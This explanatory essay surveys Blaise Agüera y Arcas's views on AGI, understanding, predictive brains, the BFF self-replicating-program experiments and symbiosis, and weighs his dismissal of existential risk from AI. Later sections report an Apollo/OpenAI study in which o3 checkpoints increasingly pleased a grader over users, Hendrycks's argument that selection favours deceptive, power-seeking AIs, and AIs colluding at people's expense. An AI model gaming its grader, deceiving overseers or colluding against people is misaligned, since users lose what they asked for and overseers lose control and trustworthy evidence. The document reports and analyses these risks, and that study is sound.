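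Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, uses a stricter definition of general intelligence. He means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities and expects one within two to three years, according to The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (October 2026). One test he has proposed is to train a model only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it can derive general relativity. The physicist David Deutsch has a similar standard, which requires a system to create new knowledge. Agüera y Arcas has objected to Deutsch's standard, telling Crockett (2025) in *Is There Anything "Artificial" About Artificial Intelligence?* that most people would fail it.

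Agüera y Arcas thought that solving open mathematical problems would make the models' intelligence harder to deny. Later, in May 2026, an internal OpenAI model solved one by disproving a conjecture that the mathematician Paul Erdős had made in 1946, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...*. This is strong evidence of original work in mathematics, but a critic who thinks general intelligence requires the full range of human abilities can accept it and still want evidence of the others.

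Other researchers use definitions that make the dispute less stark. *Position* (2023), a paper on levels of AGI, describes AGI as a system at least as capable as a human at most tasks, but it also includes a lower level called "emerging AGI", where it places the chatbots of that year. In a commentary in *Nature*, four researchers argued that AGI is here "by reasonable standards", according to Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*

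The published summary of *Artificial symbiotic intelligence*, an essay Agüera y Arcas wrote with Benjamin Bratton and James Manyika, is more cautious. It begins "AGI may arrive" and suggests that AGI could come through societies of AI agents. The essay appeared in September 2026, a year after the Long Now lecture. Either he uses "AGI" more loosely when he writes with others, or he now has something larger in mind than a single model.

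Marcus and Davis disagreed with him about facts as well as terminology. In 2023 they said that language models could not reliably multiply five-digit numbers or follow the rules of chess, and that AGI was probably several major breakthroughs away. Anyone can test the claims about multiplication and chess, but such examples quickly go out of date. It is harder to judge how many breakthroughs are still needed, though Agüera y Arcas's own remarks about memory suggest at least one.

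### Whether the models understand

In the 2022 essay, Agüera y Arcas argued that "statistics do amount to understanding, in any falsifiable sense". He thought people should stop talking about fake understanding if no test can distinguish it from real understanding. His friend Ted Chiang, the science-fiction writer, took the opposite view in *The New Yorker* in 2023. Chiang called ChatGPT a blurry JPEG of the web, meaning a compressed copy that has lost some detail.

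Agüera y Arcas told Crockett that he accepts the comparison but not the conclusion that such a system lacks intelligence. A pupil can memorise the 100 products of one-digit numbers, but there are 810,000 ways to multiply one three-digit number by another, so it is easier to learn the method. Similarly, he argued, a model that has to compress a great deal of text must work out some of the rules behind it.

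Chiang had used arithmetic to make the opposite point. A program that had worked out the rules would get large sums right, and the models of the time often got them wrong. The two men therefore agree on more than it seems. Understanding data helps a model compress it, but a model may learn only a rough approximation, and only testing it on problems unlike those in its training data can show which it has learned. Understanding is thus a matter of degree and may differ from one subject to the next.

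Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, pressed Agüera y Arcas on common sense in a public debate in Seattle. In response, he gave her a few of the puzzles that language models had gotten wrong, and she got one wrong too. He thinks critics treat a single failure as proof that a model cannot do something, though they would never judge a person that way. His complaint is fair about isolated mistakes, but her error does not show that people and models fail at the same things. He agrees that they do not, and compared them to two keys whose teeth do not match.

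### Whether brains are predictors too

After arguing that scaled-up prediction had produced general intelligence, Agüera y Arcas asked the Long Now audience whether people might also be "massively computationally scaled next word predictors", and suggested the answer might be yes. The idea that brains predict goes back at least to the 19th-century physiologist Hermann von Helmholtz. Agüera y Arcas told Crockett that the success of language models was "a very powerful vindication" of that idea.

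The success of chatbots shows that prediction can produce a great deal of intelligent behaviour. This makes the theory about brains more plausible, but his own philosophy gives a reason not to treat it as confirmed. He defines a function by what it does, so two functions are the same if they always give the same output for the same input. His favourite example is an artificial kidney made of carbon nanotubes. If it cleans the blood properly, the patient has a working kidney, whatever is inside, but taking it apart would not show how a living kidney works. Likewise, a chatbot that writes like a person may do so in a very different way.

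Language models need far more words than any child hears. Agüera y Arcas has suggested that people may need less because they have a better learning method, more inborn knowledge or teachers. He told the Poggio Lab that nobody yet knows the brain's learning rule. He also said that the transformer was the only major advance he knew of that neuroscience had not directly inspired.

In the same interview he described what brains are for. "The point of having a brain is to modulate your actions," he said, in ways that improve your own future. A brain therefore has to predict what will happen under each of several possible actions:

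P(future | past, action)

It can then choose the action that leads to the better future. A next-word predictor estimates what comes next in a text, but the basic formula doesn't measure which continuation would be better for anyone.

### The December 2026 revision

In an interview on 2 December 2026 with S. Abbas Raza, the founding editor of the website 3 Quarks Daily, Agüera y Arcas said he had emphasized prediction so much that some readers thought he saw the brain as only a next-token predictor (a token is a word or part of a word). He now stresses that reasoning means using predictions to change what one does.

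Suppose a woman walks to work nine days out of ten. A model trained on her past behaviour gives a probability of 0.9 that she will walk today. But it is raining, and she estimates her chance of getting soaked at 0.8 on foot and 0.1 by bus, so she takes the bus. The model's forecast was sensible, but it didn't help her decide. To do that, she needed predictions of how wet she would get either way, and a preference for staying dry.

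This changes the thesis of *What is Intelligence?*, where he proposed that prediction and intelligence are equivalent. A system that chooses also needs some way to rank outcomes, such as hunger, a goal or a reward, and prediction alone does not supply one. He had made a similar point in the discussion after the Long Now lecture, where he explained that he used "next-token prediction" to mean modelling the parts of the world that matter for action, in a loop where actions change what one sees next. The revision mostly makes this point central to the theory.

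Much of the theory still holds, because the woman could not have chosen well without predictions. Choosing between predicted outcomes is also an old idea in AI, so it is hardly the missing trick that researchers once expected. Agüera y Arcas can still call current models intelligent, but LaMDA is a weaker example than he thought in 2021. He wrote in 2022 that such models "say the first thing that comes to mind" and do not really deliberate. Newer models that work through a problem, detect a mistake and change their approach fit the revised account much better. They learned to do this partly through training that rewards good results, not just prediction of the next word.

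## Lectures and interviews on symbiosis and the risk from AI, 2023 to 2026

Agüera y Arcas spent most of the Long Now lecture on the origin and evolution of life rather than on chatbots and brains, because he thinks intelligence grows when simpler things merge into more complex ones. He sees AI as the latest of these mergers, and this is his main reason for dismissing the fear that it will wipe people out. His argument begins with an experiment he first got working on his laptop.

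### An experiment with random programs

The experiment, BFF, uses a variant of Brainfuck, a programming language with only eight instructions. It starts with 8,192 tapes of 64 random bytes each. A byte can have 256 values, so only one byte in 32 is an instruction and the rest do nothing. The computer repeatedly picks two tapes at random, joins them end to end, runs the result as a single program, separates the tapes and puts them back. Programs and data share the same tapes, so a program can overwrite itself or its neighbour.

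At first, a joined pair of tapes has about four instructions among its 128 bytes, and an unmatched loop bracket stops execution, so a pair performs only about two operations on average. In the run that Agüera y Arcas showed, the average had risen to 4,784 after about five million interactions. One tape existed in about 5,000 copies and the next most common in 297. He also showed a plot in which the change came abruptly, at around six million interactions. Afterwards the data compressed to about 5% of their original size, because a compression program can store one copy and refer back to it, whereas random bytes hardly compress at all.

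Nobody wrote the copying programs or rewarded copying. A tape that copies itself overwrites tapes that don't, so once a copier appears it tends to spread. In *Computational Life*, Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024) analyzed one of these programs. Its loop repeatedly copied a byte, then moved the reading position right and the writing position left. The resulting copy was backwards, but it worked just as well because the program was a palindrome.

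The published experiments usually had 131,072 tapes and ten instructions. Copiers took over in 40% of 1,000 runs within 16,000 rounds, with each tape interacting about once per round. The run in the lecture took only about 1,200 such rounds. Copiers do take over, but less reliably than one successful run makes it seem.

Agüera y Arcas tentatively concluded that life will evolve in "pretty much any universe" that has randomness and can support computation. His own team had found a counterexample in SUBLEQ, a language with a single instruction that can still, in principle, compute anything a computer can. The shortest copier the team managed to write in it was 60 bytes long, or 25 in a modified version of the language. Copiers they put into the soup by hand often took over, but none appeared from random bytes in billions of executions.

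### Whether life requires universal computation

In the lecture he also credited the mathematician John von Neumann with proving that life requires universal computation, meaning the ability to run any program. Von Neumann had imagined a Lego robot paddling around a pond of loose bricks and trying to build a copy of itself. The robot would need a tape of instructions, a machine to build whatever the tape describes, and another to copy the tape for the offspring. The tape would have to describe both machines. Von Neumann worked this out before anyone knew the structure of DNA, and living cells turned out to have a similar arrangement.

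His design proved that a machine of this kind can reproduce, but not that everything that reproduces must be like it. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (Cotler, Hongler and Hudcová, 2025) points out that Langton's loops, small grid patterns that Christopher Langton devised in the 1980s, copy themselves without being universal computers.

Cotler and his co-authors also proved that universal computation does not guarantee self-replication. They designed a grid world in which a small moving unit can run any program but halts when it meets another unit or enters a cell that another has marked. Because the units can't pass anything to each other, nothing in that world can self-replicate as the researchers define it.

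A weaker version of the claim is easier to defend. Even Langton's loops follow stored instructions, which is a limited form of computation. A universal constructor has an advantage over them, because a change to its tape can produce a new kind of offspring, and evolution needs a supply of those. But the copiers in BFF need only a short loop of code that moves bytes, though their language can do much more.

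### From merging programs to merging species

Agüera y Arcas was puzzled that copiers appeared so quickly, even with random mutation switched off. He explained this by symbiogenesis, in which simpler living things merge into a new, more complex one. The biologist Lynn Margulis argued in 1967 that mitochondria, which supply energy in the cells of animals and plants, were once free-living bacteria. In BFF, he said, single bytes occasionally copy themselves from the start, then join into short strings and later into longer ones. The abstract of *Computing, Life, and Intelligence*, another of his 2025 lectures, makes the stronger claim that such artificial life evolves by symbiogenesis and not by random mutation and selection.

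Later work from his team contradicts this. *BFF* (Knierim, Versari and colleagues, 2026), a paper he co-wrote, used a new test that detects a copier as soon as it appears, rather than after it has taken over. It then compared interacting tapes with programs made of random bytes.

| Source of the programs | Average number tested before the first copier |
|---|---|
| Tapes interacting in pairs | 5,000,000 |
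| Random bytes, all values equally likely | 29,000,000 |
| Random bytes in the proportions that interacting tapes write | 1,700,000 |
| Random bytes, about half of them instructions | 450,000 |
| The same, with the value 64 added to the instructions | 94,000 |

The value 64 helps because the tapes are 64 bytes long, so it can start the reading and writing positions at the same place on neighbouring tapes.

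Interaction did about six times better than plain random bytes. It also has in its favour that the interacting tapes improved their mixtures unaided, while people chose the other favourable mixtures. But a simple method, tossing a coin to decide whether each byte is an instruction, worked about eleven times better than interaction.

Knierim and colleagues also restricted mergers by cancelling interactions that copied together too many pieces with separate histories. Copiers still appeared, somewhat more slowly under the tightest limits, but no longer took over. Mergers therefore seem to matter for the spread of copiers but not for their origin. The team still believes that living things benefit greatly from recombining genes but no longer considers BFF a good model of how they do it.

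The case for symbiogenesis therefore has to rest on evidence from biology. Agüera y Arcas argued that ordinary mutation has no built-in tendency towards complexity, whereas a merger adds information about how the partners fit together. He cited a 1995 article by Eörs Szathmáry and John Maynard Smith on eight major transitions in the history of life, including the origin of many-celled animals, and said that smaller mergers happen all the time. Only about 1.5% of the human genome codes for proteins, and much of the rest comes from viruses and other elements that copy themselves within DNA. One gene of viral origin helps form the placenta, and mice without Arc, another such gene, cannot form lasting memories.

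Margulis was right about mitochondria, but as Agüera y Arcas acknowledged, few biologists accepted her view that merging drives evolution in general. An animal's body grows from one cell whose descendants stay together, rather than from two species joining. Many of the self-copying elements in DNA also do nothing useful for their host, and some cause disease when they land inside a gene.

He then extended the idea to societies. Nobody can transplant an organ or travel to the moon alone, so he credited these achievements to a collective that includes cows, wheat and steam engines as well as people. People built machines that burned fossil fuel, and the machines in turn allowed the population to grow nearly tenfold from about a billion at the start of the Industrial Revolution. When Benjamin Bratton, the philosopher who hosted the discussion afterwards, asked whether humans and AI might be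 a ninth major transition, Agüera y Arcas said yes. His test was "how big a deal it is on a planetary scale", which measures impact but gives little indication of whether two things have merged.

### The case against existential risk

Agüera y Arcas told the Long Now audience that critics who consider AI fake and critics who expect it to kill everyone were both wrong. He saw no reason to think AI would differ from earlier symbioses. In 2025 he took the same position in Into the Impossible's *Is AI Our PARTNER or Our ENEMY?*, an interview with the physicist Brian Keating, and on *The Trajectory*, a podcast about which intelligences should steer the future after humanity.

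He began with dominance, saying that one monkey may fight another for a mate but that it makes no sense to extend that kind of ranking to relations between species. This is a fair criticism of films in which robots want to rule the world, but one species can destroy another without wanting to dominate it. Hunters wiped out Steller's sea cow, a huge relative of the manatee, within about thirty years of its discovery by Europeans in 1741, because they wanted its meat and fat. Other species have died out because people wanted the land they lived on.

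In the usual argument for existential risk, a very capable AI pursues a goal its makers did not intend, and people are harmed because they are in the way or because it uses what they need. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known proponents of this view, published a book the same month as the lecture. When Bratton brought it up, Agüera y Arcas joked about a "cage match" and did not discuss the book's argument.

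He also said that older forms of life persist. Bacteria survived the appearance of more complex cells and gained new places to live in animals' guts. Bratton suggested that humans would likewise persist as part of a larger whole, and Agüera y Arcas agreed. He added that he did not want to sound "too Pollyanna", since the history of life includes "aggressive symbioses" and "die offs".

That concession matters because people belong to one species, and most species that ever lived are extinct, even though bacteria as a group have survived for billions of years. Survival can also mean losing independence. Human mitochondria can't live outside a cell and have kept 37 genes, whereas a free-living bacterium usually has thousands. Cattle, which Agüera y Arcas counts as part of the human collective, number well over a billion, but people decide where they live and when they die. The wild ancestor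 of cattle, the aurochs, died out in 1627. If people permanently lost control of their lives in the same way, that would be an existential catastrophe even if nobody died.

Another of his premises is that AI is not really separate from humanity. He pointed out in the lecture that companies train it on text that people wrote. In 2023, in the first of two video interviews with The Stranger, a Seattle newspaper, he argued that AI is, in the newspaper's paraphrase, "exactly us". In the second he argued that it is much more than a tool. Together, the two ideas offer little reassurance. If AI is more than a tool, it may act in ways that nobody chose. Its human origins don't guarantee that it will be safe, since people have always been a danger to each other.

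*The Illusion of AI's Existential Risk*, an essay he published in *Noema* in July 2023 with the AI researchers Blake Richards, Dhanya Sridhar and Guillaume Lajoie, includes a premise he did not develop in the lecture, that AI depends on people to build its chips and keep the power on. Destroying people would therefore destroy AI too. This argument is strong for the AI of 2023, but it weakens as machines take over more of that work. Even an AI that still depended on people could do them great harm, as a parasite can to its host.

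### Selection, cooperation and training

Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, used evolution to reach the opposite conclusion in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). Natural selection needs variation, inheritance and differences in how well things spread. AI systems vary, developers build new ones from the most successful old ones, and companies and armies drop those that compete badly. A company that lets AI make quick decisions may beat one that waits for a manager's approval, so people may hand over control gradually without meaning to. Hendrycks expected this competition to favour systems that deceive people and gain power.

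BFF is a small example of selection that nobody intended, and it ended with copiers overwriting most of the other tapes. We can't use it to predict how AI companies will behave, but it doesn't particularly support the idea of peaceful coexistence either.

The lecture contained a partial reply, though Agüera y Arcas did not mention Hendrycks. Members of a group do better if they can predict one another, and he said that agents who see others as similar to themselves can reach cooperative outcomes that classical game theory rules out. Suppose two agents get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both refuse. If only one refuses, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Refusing pays more whatever the other does. But if an agent believes that the other will make the same choice as itself with probability p, it expects

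3p from cooperating, and p + 5(1 − p) from refusing.

Cooperating is better when p is above 5/7, or about 0.71. Some decision theorists reject this reasoning because one agent's choice does not cause the other's. Even if the reasoning is sound, it applies most clearly to two copies of the same AI model and much less clearly to a model and a person. It could just as easily lead AIs to cooperate with each other at people's expense.

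Hendrycks's argument has a weak point too. Developers can select models that do what their users want, much as people breed dogs to be friendly, but only if they can tell which models those are. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark et al., July 2026), a paper from Apollo Research and OpenAI, studied versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one training run. The researchers taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and that its users or developers wanted another. Later versions more often did what the grader wanted.

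So training can teach a model to please its grader, which makes a high score weaker evidence of how the model will behave when what the grader rewards differs from what the user wants. This also weakens the idea that AI is simply "us", because such a tendency can come from the scoring rather than from human text. However, the training run included no safety training, and the researchers had planted the conflicting beliefs. The models did not try to escape or take power, so the result supports one step in the argument for existential risk but not its conclusion.

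Some of Agüera y Arcas's colleagues at Google are less confident than he is. Lila Ibrahim of Google DeepMind said in August 2026 that the risk of extinction was "not zero". That could mean almost any number, and the statement includes no reason for her belief. Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan, writing for the DeepMind Institute, want developers to keep AI reasoning readable so that people can monitor it for "scheming and deception".

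### The harms he takes seriously

Agüera y Arcas does worry about other effects of AI, including its energy use. In the Long Now discussion he said the rate of growth in that use was more of a problem than the present amount. He guessed that computing for neural networks could become about a thousand times more efficient, but said exponential growth would use up the gain "pretty fast". If demand grew 3.72 times a year, the rate he gave for the size of models, a thousandfold improvement would last a little over five years. He hoped that AI would help make fusion power work, and noted that nearly all the Sun's light misses the planets.

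He also worried about livelihoods. Capitalism ties people's economic survival to what they produce, and he expected this to cause growing problems for artists and everyone else as AI does more of the work. The *Noema* essay argued that talk of extinction distracts from harms like these. It may, but the urgency of one risk does not make another unlikely, and a government can regulate today's AI while preparing for a more dangerous kind.

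### Societies of agents and "prosocial values"

In 2026 he wrote more about how AI agents could go wrong and what might keep them in check. In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) expect billions of people to work with hundreds of billions of AI agents, and intelligence to grow "like a city". They reject the idea of a single mind that improves itself until it far surpasses humanity. They see a small version of this collective intelligence in current reasoning models, which improve their answers by simulating a debate between different points of view.

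The usual way to align a model is to have people rate its answers and train it towards the ones they prefer. Evans and colleagues compare this to a parent correcting a child, and doubt that it can work for billions of agents. They propose "institutional alignment" instead. A court works because the roles of judge, attorney and jury have rules, whoever fills them. Evans and colleagues want similar roles for AI. For example, a labour department's AI might check a company's hiring software for discrimination, and a court's AI might check the risk assessments of another branch of government. People would stay involved, and no intelligence, human or artificial, would regulate itself.

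Agüera y Arcas returned to the subject in September in the essay for the DeepMind Institute, written with Bratton and James Manyika. They wrote that people must learn to "orchestrate, govern, and live within" networks of agents. Mark Neely, an adviser on AI governance, reported in *Agent networks* (2026) that they also held that how well a role works does not depend directly on whether a person or an AI fills it. He accepted this for the quality of the work but not for accountability, since a named person must still answer for the system. On 22 October, Agüera y Arcas was due to speak again in San Francisco, with the writer Baratunde Thurston, on how cooperation rather than dominance will shape humanity's survival, according to Long Now's *Baratunde Thurston & Blaise Agüera y Arcas* (2026). In the December interview with S. Abbas Raza, Agüera y Arcas said that agents need "prosocial values"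 to be aligned with each other and with people.

This is consistent with calling existential risk an illusion, if the illusion is a single all-powerful machine that turns on humanity. Evans and colleagues say that fear of such a machine leads to policies against "a technology that may never exist". On this view, aligning agents is like running a city, where crime and corruption are serious problems but seldom threaten the city's existence.

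It fits much less well with the broader claim that symbiosis makes catastrophe unlikely. If agents must be given prosocial values, living alongside people is not enough to instill them, and somebody could fail to provide them. Having many agents also prevents only disasters that involve a single ruler, and Hendrycks's scenario has no such ruler. His remedies include better motives for AI agents and institutions that encourage cooperation, which is close to what Agüera y Arcas now recommends.

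The comparison with human institutions is also incomplete. Courts and governments restrain the powerful partly because rulers need other people to work, pay taxes and fight, and those people can refuse. A society that no longer needed human labour would lose that restraint. AI auditors might also share the faults of the systems they audit if both were trained in similar ways. Evans and colleagues want people to remain "in the loop", but do not explain what would keep people there once a faster system could work without them.
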